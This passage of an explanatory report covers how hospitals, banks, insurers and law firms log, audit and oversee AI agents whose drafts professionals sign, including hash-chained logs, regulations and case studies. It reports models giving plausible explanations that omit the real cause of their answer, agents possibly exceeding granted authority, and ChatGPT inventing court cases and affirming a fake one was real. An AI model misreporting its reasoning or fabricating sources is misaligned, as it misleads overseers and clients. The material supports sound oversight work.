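FHIR, the standard format for health records, has two kinds of entry for this purpose. An AuditEvent shows who did what to which record, when and why, and whether the action succeeded. The system that answers a request usually creates the AuditEvent. A Provenance entry shows who or what produced a particular version of a record, when and from which sources. It usually comes from the system that creates the content, and it can carry a digital signature.

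Fetching the medication list creates no new content, so it produces only an AuditEvent. Saving the draft produces both an AuditEvent and a Provenance entry. The AuditEvent shows that the agent wrote to the drafts folder at 02:20, and the Provenance entry links draft 1 to version 6 of the medication list and the four creatinine values. When the physician signs, another Provenance entry identifies the signed summary as her revision of draft 1. A privacy officer would search the AuditEvents to find out who opened the patient's record last month, while a doctor would follow the Provenance links to find out where the 5 mg came from.

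A link from the whole summary to twenty source records doesn't help an auditor much in checking a single sentence. Zheng and colleagues therefore want an auditor to be able to trace a claim to each of the records the model condensed into it. Both FHIR formats also predate language-model agents, so the hospital has to decide where to store the instructions and model settings and how to link them to the draft.

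### How hash chaining exposes later changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can change it after a complaint without being noticed. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a number calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A toy version shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the time and the dose, and keep the last three digits:

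| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10, agent reads warfarin 5 mg | 0 × 7 + 210 + 5 = 215 | 215 |
| 02:20, agent saves draft with 5 mg | 215 × 7 + 220 + 5 = 1,730 | 730 |
| 08:34, physician signs 4 mg | 730 × 7 + 834 + 4 = 5,948 | 948 |

Suppose someone later changes the draft's dose to 4 mg to make the agent look right. The calculation for that entry gives 729, which doesn't match the stored 730. If they replace the stored fingerprint too, the calculation for the physician's entry gives 941 instead of 948. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

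The toy rule is easy to cheat: changing the time to 02:21 as well would return the fingerprint to 730. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate the entire chain. Shah and Kathrotia say their design does not protect against this. A hospital can guard against it by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation. The outside copy also reveals when someone has deleted the most recent entries, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still intact.

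Hash chaining can't detect an event that nobody logged. If the physician phoned a colleague about the dose, or the agent reached the internet by a route outside the monitored software, the chain would still look complete. It also can't detect an entry that was already false or outdated when it was logged. If the physician had signed the old warfarin dose, the chain would be just as intact.

### What the law requires

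In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. They must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports, and give each user a unique identifier. The rule does not list the fields a log must contain or set specific requirements for prompts or drafts. It requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years but does not state whether this includes every log entry.

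In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The name of the person who verified the result would be just as useful in the logs of medical systems, but Article 12 does not specifically require it.

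Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers such as hospitals, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes. Six months is short for medicine, where a patient may not learn for years that a summary left out a follow-up scan. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep the log for as long as it keeps the summary.

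### Why the system proposed it

A complete log can establish what happened, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent proposed a particular text. If the hospital asks the model for its reasons and logs the answer, the model generates that answer in the same way as the draft, without access to a record of its own computation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a hospital can't tell from an explanation alone whether it omits one.

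A better test is to remove one finding from the recorded information, run the agent again and see whether its decision changes. If an agent proposed a lower dose because of the patient's poor kidney function, the proposal should change when the creatinine results are missing.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint, describes a system that makes this test fast. Its agent, Decision2Care, writes no text. At each step, the agent's model receives the information gathered so far and a list of options, such as possible diagnoses, and returns a probability for each option. Ordinary software then carries out the most probable action, and orders a particular test if its probability is at least 50%. The log contains the question, the information available, the probabilities and the rule applied. The average case took 233 questions.

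Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases, in a median of 2.2 seconds per case. MIRA-v2, a language-model agent, reached 86.1% to 91.7%, depending on the model behind it, and took more than 90 seconds. Decision2Care is easily checked, but it was less accurate than the best version of MIRA-v2, mostly because it often recorded gallstones without recording the accompanying inflammation of the gallbladder.

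One patient had recently had her gallbladder removed because it was inflamed. Before any test, Decision2Care still gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 89%, and gave a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, 5%. The embolism was the right diagnosis, and its probability rose to 45% after a scan of her abdomen and 96% after a scan of her chest. A reviewer can follow this change step by step in the log.

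To check which evidence the final diagnoses depended on, Bao and colleagues removed one source at a time:

| Source removed | Cases that had it | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase, two pancreatic enzymes | 152 | 9.9 |
| The same enzymes, pancreatitis patients only | 37 | 54.1 |

Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Removing the enzymes had a large effect, which is reassuring because guidelines use them to diagnose pancreatitis. A small effect is harder to interpret. If two findings carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing, even though the diagnosis depends on having at least one of them.

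The test was also useful for examining errors. Decision2Care's confidence was high enough for it to keep 269 of the 546 cases instead of referring them to a clinician, and it got four of those wrong. In all four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. When the researchers removed that report, three of the diagnoses became correct. One of the three was arguably not a mistake, since the agent had recorded the bleeding that a scan showed after an operation, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

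In the remaining case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (gallbladder inflammation), and the agent adopted that diagnosis. The patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the agent had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the result for one of those enzymes, lipase, from her record, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the agent's confidence fell low enough for the case to be referred to a clinician. A written explanation from the agent might have sounded sensible without showing how much it relied on one phrase in the ultrasound report.

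No clinician used these logs while treating a patient, so the study doesn't show how long such a review takes or whether it improves care. The study's task, choosing from a list of diagnoses, also differs from writing a discharge summary. A hospital could still remove a finding and check whether a particular dose or sentence in the summary changes. Because a text-writing agent's output varies from run to run, the hospital would need several runs with the finding and several without. The most expensive version of MIRA-v2 cost about 15 cents and took 100 seconds per case. At that rate, ten runs with the finding and ten without would cost about $3 and take just over half an hour, which is reasonable for a disputed case but not for every summary.

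The hospital also needs access to the same model. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the version number in the log identifies a model that nobody can run any more. Bao and colleagues reached similar accuracy with two other models that ran on a single small computer, and a hospital could keep a copy of a model of that size.

### Whether the expert exercised judgement

A log can show that a physician did not use her judgement more reliably than it can show that she did. If she signs a two-page summary three seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it, but if she signs after four minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else. In the sample log, the corrected warfarin dose is good evidence that she checked that line, but not that she checked the rest.

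An unchanged draft doesn't show whether the physician reviewed it, because a careful physician would also leave a correct draft alone. Zheng and colleagues require a signed reason for each override, which makes disagreement easy to trace. But these reasons show little about agreement, which is where automation bias occurs. Planted test drafts can measure how carefully physicians review in general, but not whether a particular physician read a particular summary.

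### Turning logs into monitoring

The same entries, added up over thousands of cases, can show whether the workflow is getting better or worse. The edit rate is the share of drafts that physicians change, even if only in style. The override rate is the share in which they reject or reverse something clinically important. A hospital can also track the time per review and the errors found later through random checks, complaints or calls from family doctors.

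*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor after launch. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* does the same in its plan for Article 72, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems on the market. But an override rate means little by itself. In the notation used earlier, it equals p·d + (1 − p)·f, so very different wards can have the same rate:

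| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that physicians correct | 18 | 20 |
| Correct drafts that physicians spoil | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong summaries after review | 4 | 180 |

Suppose Ward A has a good agent and attentive physicians, while Ward B has a poor agent and physicians who miss 90% of its errors. Both wards could have low override rates, so a manager who sees only those rates might think both are doing well. Review times don't distinguish the wards either, since good drafts and careless physicians both make reviews shorter.

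The hospital can tell the wards apart only by looking for errors that got through. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, proposes that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the draft. Comparing the two can show what the software regularly leaves out. On a ward with forty summaries a day, the physicians would write two extra notes a day between them.

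Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results, as Penda Health did with its unresolved red alerts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, still lists what result should prompt a response as a question for future research, so most hospitals will have to decide this for themselves. The American Medical Association's framework, as Kallur summarises it, makes an agent's authority depend on "demonstrated performance", which a hospital can't judge without monitoring data.

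Some evidence suggests that hospitals launch systems without a plan for this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The short article doesn't name the review, which makes the claim hard to check. Its headline also overstates the finding, since a study may not mention oversight that exists. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share of studies describing such oversight could be as high as 22%.

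*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which developed a checklist for Britain's National Health Service, found a similar weakness in two AI deployments. When the deployments went live or began a pilot, their plans for monitoring and stopping the system were less complete than their arrangements for data protection and procurement. Two deployments are too few to show how common the problem is, and nobody tested whether different raters would have scored them the same way.

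### The costs of keeping logs

A detailed log creates a second copy of the most sensitive parts of the chart, often in a system that fewer people watch. Replacing the data with fingerprints doesn't necessarily hide it. There are only about a billion possible US social security numbers, so a computer can quickly calculate the fingerprint of every one and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed fingerprints, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. They recommend keeping full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store. Storing the text separately also lets the hospital delete a patient's text later, if it has to, without breaking the chain, which contains only the fingerprint.

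Logs also expose staff to surveillance. Managers can use review times to find wards where staff are too busy to check drafts, or to rank physicians by speed. Physicians who expect to be ranked may leave drafts open longer or make pointless edits, which would make the measures unreliable. A hospital could reduce this risk by reporting results only for whole wards and opening an individual's entries only to investigate a particular case, though managers would have to keep to that rule even when money is tight.

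People will never read most of the entries. Forty summaries a day with nine entries each make 360 lines, and forty Decision2Care cases would produce more than 9,000 questions. Unread entries matter most when actions take effect without approval, because the log may then be the only form of oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accepts such after-the-fact auditing for some administrative tasks.

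Ordinary software can screen the audit trail first. Each week, it could list the summaries in which the physician signed off on the draft's medicines unchanged, even though the patient's medication list had changed since the agent read it. On most wards, this weekly list would probably be short enough for a pharmacist to check every case.

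## Evidence from finance, insurance and legal work

Banks, insurers and law firms often use the same arrangement as the hospital ward, in which software prepares a case and a professional signs it off. Some handle far more cases per reviewer than a hospital does. Lawsuits and public court records have shown how carefully some of these professionals checked cases before signing.

### Money-laundering alerts

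Suppose a bakery deposits $9,000 in cash four times in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime, so the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. An agent collects the account history, earlier alerts and any news about the owners, then drafts a page that compares the deposits with last year's sales and recommends closing or escalating the alert. An analyst decides which to do. If she escalates it, an investigator looks further, and compliance staff decide whether to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.

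US rules make the bank responsible for reporting and require it to put a named person in charge of compliance, but they don't require a person to read every alert. A bank doesn't break a rule by letting an agent close alerts, but it is responsible for any reportable case the agent closes. FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file a report, so there may be little record of a wrongly closed alert unless the bank chooses to log it.

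Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts, because few alerts lead to a report. The 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4%. An agent that recommended closing every alert would have matched the banks' final decisions 96% of the time, but it would have missed every reportable case. An agent that reviewed 1,000 alerts, 40 of them reportable, and wrongly closed 10 and wrongly escalated 50 would be right only 94% of the time, but it would find 30 of the 40 reportable alerts.

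The analyst rarely learns whether she was right. In the same survey, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports. At that rate, the 40 reports from 1,000 alerts would lead to one or two follow-ups. The bank also isn't allowed to tell the customer about a report, so the customer can't point out a mistake.

No independent group appears to have published an error rate for language-model agents that do this work. A bank can estimate its own by checking a random sample of closed alerts, as a hospital can by checking a random sample of unreviewed drafts. A vendor's figure for the time analysts save can't replace this check, because an agent that closes alerts too readily also saves time.

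### What US financial supervisors expect

The main US guidance on financial models does not cover agents. The three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026, as announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

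In the bakery example, the guidance would cover a statistical score that ranks alerts, but not the agent that drafts the recommendation or a fixed rule that flags repeated deposits just under $10,000. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. Even where the guidance applies, it isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize banks just for departing from it.

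On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it indicates what examiners may ask.

The framework bases controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the system is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists some of the OCC's examples. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes money-laundering alerts needs tighter controls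 than one that only recommends closing them.

The OCC also wants human oversight to be effective. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and a high volume of approvals may undermine the review. A bank that has a person approve every alert could therefore still face questions about how many that person handles in an hour. Examiners may also look for records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

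US brokerages answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Its latest oversight report, published in December 2025, covers agents for the first time. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises the monitoring that FINRA describes, which includes logging prompts and outputs, tracking model versions, and having people check regularly for errors. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that firms have told FINRA's staff that some are beginning to explore agents that monitor alerts for money laundering and market manipulation, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace. FINRA has added no new rules for agents, but its existing rules still apply.

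Supervisors are still finding out how banks use AI. In June 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, regulators were asking more specific questions about what limits banks place on agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). These inquiries have not yet produced public figures on how often human reviewers catch errors.

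### How often workflow builders include an approval step

The largest count of approval steps comes from general business software. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for connecting language models to email, databases and other services with little programming. They traced whether a model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message, and what came between the two.

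| What stands between the model's output and an external action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software, such as a format check or a branching rule | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 26.52% |
| A person's approval | 2.78% |
| No path to an external action found | 22.71% |
| The analysis could not trace the model's output | 6.20% |

Only about a quarter of the templates connect the model directly to an action. Among the templates where the model's output can reach an action, 3.9% include a person's approval. The software in between doesn't necessarily check whether the output is true. In one template for tracking invoices, the software repairs the format of the model's answer, removes duplicates and compares the result with existing records. If a case is still ambiguous, a person decides whether to mark the invoice as paid. If the model misreads an amount but the result looks normal, the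 error can pass all of these checks.

The figures describe templates that people chose to share, many of them probably demonstrations, rather than systems that banks or hospitals run. Tang and colleagues could not see how anyone used the templates. They counted a human step only if the template clearly labelled it as one, so they may have missed some. But they classed a whole template as human-approved if any path included approval, even if another path sent messages without it. Saving an email as a draft may also have counted as an external action, although a person still has to send it.

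One of the better templates sends AI-written text to a reviewer. It publishes the text if the reviewer approves it, stops it if the reviewer rejects it, and passes the request to a manager if the reviewer doesn't respond. A bank or hospital also needs to plan for a reviewer who doesn't respond.

### Prior authorization by an insurer

Suppose the pneumonia patient had been too weak to go home, and her doctors had asked her insurer to pay for three weeks in a nursing facility. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US public insurance for older people. Asking for approval before treatment is called prior authorization.

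An agent reads the request and the hospital's records, compares them with the coverage criteria and marks each criterion as met, unmet or lacking evidence. It drafts an approval or a referral to the insurer's physician. Medicare's rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it, but they don't require this for an approval. The same agent could therefore work at A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient when it approves and at A2 when it proposes a denial.

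This asymmetry protects the patient only if the physician checks the record as well as the draft. If the agent overlooks a physiotherapist's note that the patient can't climb stairs, it will mark that criterion as unmet, and the physician will find the mistake only by searching the record.

### Approval in name only

Cigna, a large US insurer, provides the best-known example of reviewers who did not search patients' files, though it predates the use of language models for this work. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the procedure justified. If it wasn't, the system queued the claim for a company doctor to deny. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told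 the reporters that he could deny 50 claims in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that PxDx helped it pay routine claims faster and didn't deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment, but patients could still receive the bill. Cigna's better argument might be that comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. But then the insurer should openly call the denial automated, test the list for errors and give patients an easy way to correct them. A doctor's signature suggests that someone considered the patient's circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

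A reviewer can also spend longer on a case and still have no real say in the decision. nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. If the forecast was 20 days, staff could depart from it by less than five hours either way. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

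Patients' families sued UnitedHealth over the nH Predict algorithm in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, so the families could argue that leaving those decisions to an algorithm broke the contract. The ruling did not settle how much the algorithm had decided, and the case moved to discovery, in which the parties must hand over evidence.

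The families also alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed its denials nearly always won. But only a small and probably untypical share of patients appeal, so the success rate of appeals can be very different from the overall error rate. Across Medicare Advantage as a whole, the research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied prior authorization requests in 2023 and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. When the inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from one week in 2019, physicians and coding experts found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The years differ, but the random sample is a much better guide to the overall error rate. An error rate of 13% would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrong denials a year.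 Both figures combine decisions that used an algorithm with those that didn't.

### Who profits from a wrong denial

An insurer can profit from a wrong denial, whereas the earlier rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost assumed that an uncaught error harms the organisation. Suppose each wrong denial saves the insurer $1,000, 12% of the patients appeal, and all who appeal win. The insurer then pays out an average of $120 per wrong denial and keeps $880. Catching the error before the denial goes out would cost it that $880 plus the reviewer's time. This example leaves out fines, lawsuits and the cost of handling appeals, any of which could reverse the incentive if large enough.

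California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools at the insurers it covers from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, and the tool must use the patient's own medical history instead of relying only on group data. The law does not set a minimum review time or the share of the tool's errors that reviewers must catch, so a regulator would still need logs like Cigna's to prove that a clinician had signed without reviewing the case. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to the health plans that large US employers fund themselves.

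Medicare is testing prior authorization with AI in its traditional public programme, where prior authorization used to be rare. The WISeR model began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Technology companies review the requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails the coverage rules. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality. This gives the companies, which employ the clinicians, a reason to prefer denials, although Medicare can audit them and penalise bad ones. An independent check of a random sample of denials would show whether those safeguards are enough.

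### A court filing

Suppose the pneumonia patient bleeds after going home, her family sues the hospital, and the hospital asks the court to dismiss the case. The family's lawyer has an agent search a database of court decisions and draft a reply. The draft states the relevant law, cites earlier cases for each point and applies them to the patient's records. The lawyer decides which arguments to make, checks the citations and signs.

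In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or make a serious case for changing it. She can have an agent do the search, but she remains responsible for checking the result.

Each citation needs three checks. Ordinary software can confirm that the case exists, and established legal databases can show whether a later court has overturned it. Somebody still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the sentence in the draft. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) counted failures of that kind in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study that put more than 200 questions to legal research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it:

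| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

The legal tools did better than GPT-4 because they retrieved real documents, but a real case described wrongly is harder to notice than an invented one. Some questions were deliberately difficult or contained a false premise, so error rates in everyday work may be lower. The tools have changed since then. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave three other legal tools and ChatGPT overall scores of 74% to 78% on legal research questions, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. That test did not include the Lexis or Westlaw tools, so it doesn't show whether they have improved.

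Neither test measured lawyers using the tools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) came closer with a randomized trial of 127 law students. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview worked faster and often better, but included more invented material in their work. Those who used Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, also worked faster and included about as little invented material as students without AI.

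### Lawyers who signed without checking

Court sanctions show that lawyers may not check an LLM's work even when they have a personal duty to do so and the check is simple. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. Six of those cases did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

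A second law firm's involvement did not prevent citation errors in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case. A lawyer used several AI tools, including legal ones, to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at the second firm, who put its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,100.

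In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from the case, because she thought fines were not deterring others. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court decisions about invented citations worldwide, had listed several hundred by late 2025. Many involved people who represented themselves, and the list includes only cases in which somebody noticed the errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no such errors, so the list can't show how often lawyers catch them.

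Automation bias may explain some of these failures, but several of the lawyers never checked the citations because they assumed that the tool or a colleague already had. A law firm can guard against this more easily than against a subtle misreading. It can have software block any filing with a citation the software can't find, and require a named person to open each cited case that it does find.

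### How this compares with medicine

The sectors differ in who discovers an error, how soon, and whether anyone can still put it right:

| Work | When an error comes to light | What people can still undo | Who bears the harm | What the organisation gains from haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Days to months later, perhaps when the patient falls ill | The letter, but not a bleed | The patient | Physicians' time |
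| Closing a money-laundering alert | Often never | The bank can report late, but the money may be gone | Victims of the crime, and the bank if a supervisor finds out | Analysts' time, set against the risk of fines |
| Denying prior authorization | Within weeks if the patient appeals, otherwise often never | The refusal to pay, but not the missed treatment | The patient | Reviewers' time and the cost of the treatment |
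| Court filing | Often within weeks | The lawyer can correct it before the court rules | The client, and the lawyer if the court imposes sanctions | Lawyers' time |

A model's mistakes are easiest to catch in law, because the cited cases are public and the other side has a paid lawyer with every reason to look for errors. This is largely why so many invented citations have come to light. No opposing side checks a discharge summary, and the family doctor who receives it usually can't see the hospital's notes. A ward may therefore hear of few errors because fewer people are looking for them than in a court case.

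The incentives also limit what insurers can learn from the clinical trials. Penda Health wanted its officers to act on good advice, and it coached them until more did. An insurer's physician who catches a wrong denial raises her employer's costs, and a manager could discourage her by setting a quota. She might catch a much smaller share of errors than an equally skilled doctor on a ward. A regulator could measure that share by planting test denials in her queue, provided the insurer doesn't know which they are.

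## Who is responsible for the decision in law

If the pneumonia patient had gone home with the old warfarin dose in her summary and then bled, her family could have blamed the physician who signed it, the hospital that set up the workflow or the company that supplied the model. Courts settle such disputes after the harm, but other laws apply before a hospital or employer uses the software. Many of these laws depend on whether the software supports a person's decision or effectively makes it.

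### The FDA's four criteria

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and the maker may need the agency's permission to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria:

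1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

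The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends telling the professional which data the software used, how its developers built and validated it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The professional has the time and training to assess the suggestions but can't see which inputs the program considered, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which variables drove the recommendation, so the program still counts as a device.

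The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. Software that recommends a specific treatment still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This protects the maker less than an exemption would, because the FDA can later decide to enforce the rules against a product, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out.

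The revision changed less for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the same overall approach. The agency reasons that a professional in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

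### Two agents under the criteria

Applied to the discharge agent and to several versions of an agent that advises on warfarin, the criteria probably give these results:

| What the agent does | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles a discharge summary, with a source for each statement | Not a device | The FDA lists discharge papers among its examples of exempt summaries |
| Lists several reasonable warfarin doses and the results behind them | Not a device | The physician chooses and can review the basis |
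| Recommends one dose | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Enforcement depends on whether other doses would also be appropriate |
| Tells an emergency doctor to give a bleeding patient a drug that reverses warfarin | Device | The advice is specific and time-critical |
| Changes the dose itself | Device | The agent replaces the physician's judgment |

The discharge agent's regulatory status depends on whether it only compiles information. The FDA's example is software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional prepare the discharge papers. If the agent starts proposing new doses in the summary, then regardless of what the hospital calls it, it becomes an agent that recommends treatment.

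Even a pure summary might not meet the fourth criterion. The physician can check the warfarin dose against the medication list, but nobody can describe a general language model's training data well enough for her to judge whether it represents her patients. The FDA accepts other ways of making a recommendation reviewable, so links to the record might be enough. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might have to describe, and Covington lists the lack of discussion of AI as one of its gaps.

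The first criterion can be hard to apply. The FDA treats a series of troponin tests (a blood test for heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern, which would make software that analyses it a device, but it allows software that interprets the daily results of a routine blood panel. An agent that tracks INR values over weeks also works with repeated measurements, but it seems closer to the second example. An agent for the tumour board could use a mutation that a doctor enters from an authorised test, but could not analyse the patient's raw genetic data.

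The FDA's criteria depend on what the maker intends and what the software lets the physician do, not on what she does. If every statement in the summary has a link, the software is still exempt when she signs after three seconds without opening any of them. The criteria therefore cover much of the second condition of the earlier test for support, that the expert can see the evidence, but they don't measure whether she changes the outcome when the draft is wrong.

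### California's duty to protect clinical judgment

A new California law, AB 1979, regulates health care providers instead of AI makers. From January 2027, hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional can exercise independent judgment when AI output informs a patient's care.

The legislature weakened this duty as the bill advanced. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version describes a requirement to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgment in approving it. By July, according to the Medical Board of California, the hospital had to take only "reasonable steps", and the professional had to retain only the ability to exercise judgment. A physician with forty summaries to sign may have that ability but no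 time to use it. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a hospital that gives her ten minutes for all forty has taken reasonable steps.

The California Hospital Association reasonably objected that nobody could enforce the stricter wording's duty to "ensure" independent judgment, because it fell on the hospital while the clinician makes the judgment. The association also warned that the definitions would cover AI-written discharge summaries.

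The law also forbids these organisations to let AI independently perform clinical work that legally requires a licence. According to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, the law does not prohibit automated documentation that involves no professional judgment. Deciding whether a patient's anaemia belongs in her summary involves judgment, so the discharge agent may not fit that exception. If it does not, the physician's review keeps the agent from doing the work independently, so it matters legally that the physician actually checks the summary.

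### What an overseer must be able to do in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets out the overseer's role in more detail. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
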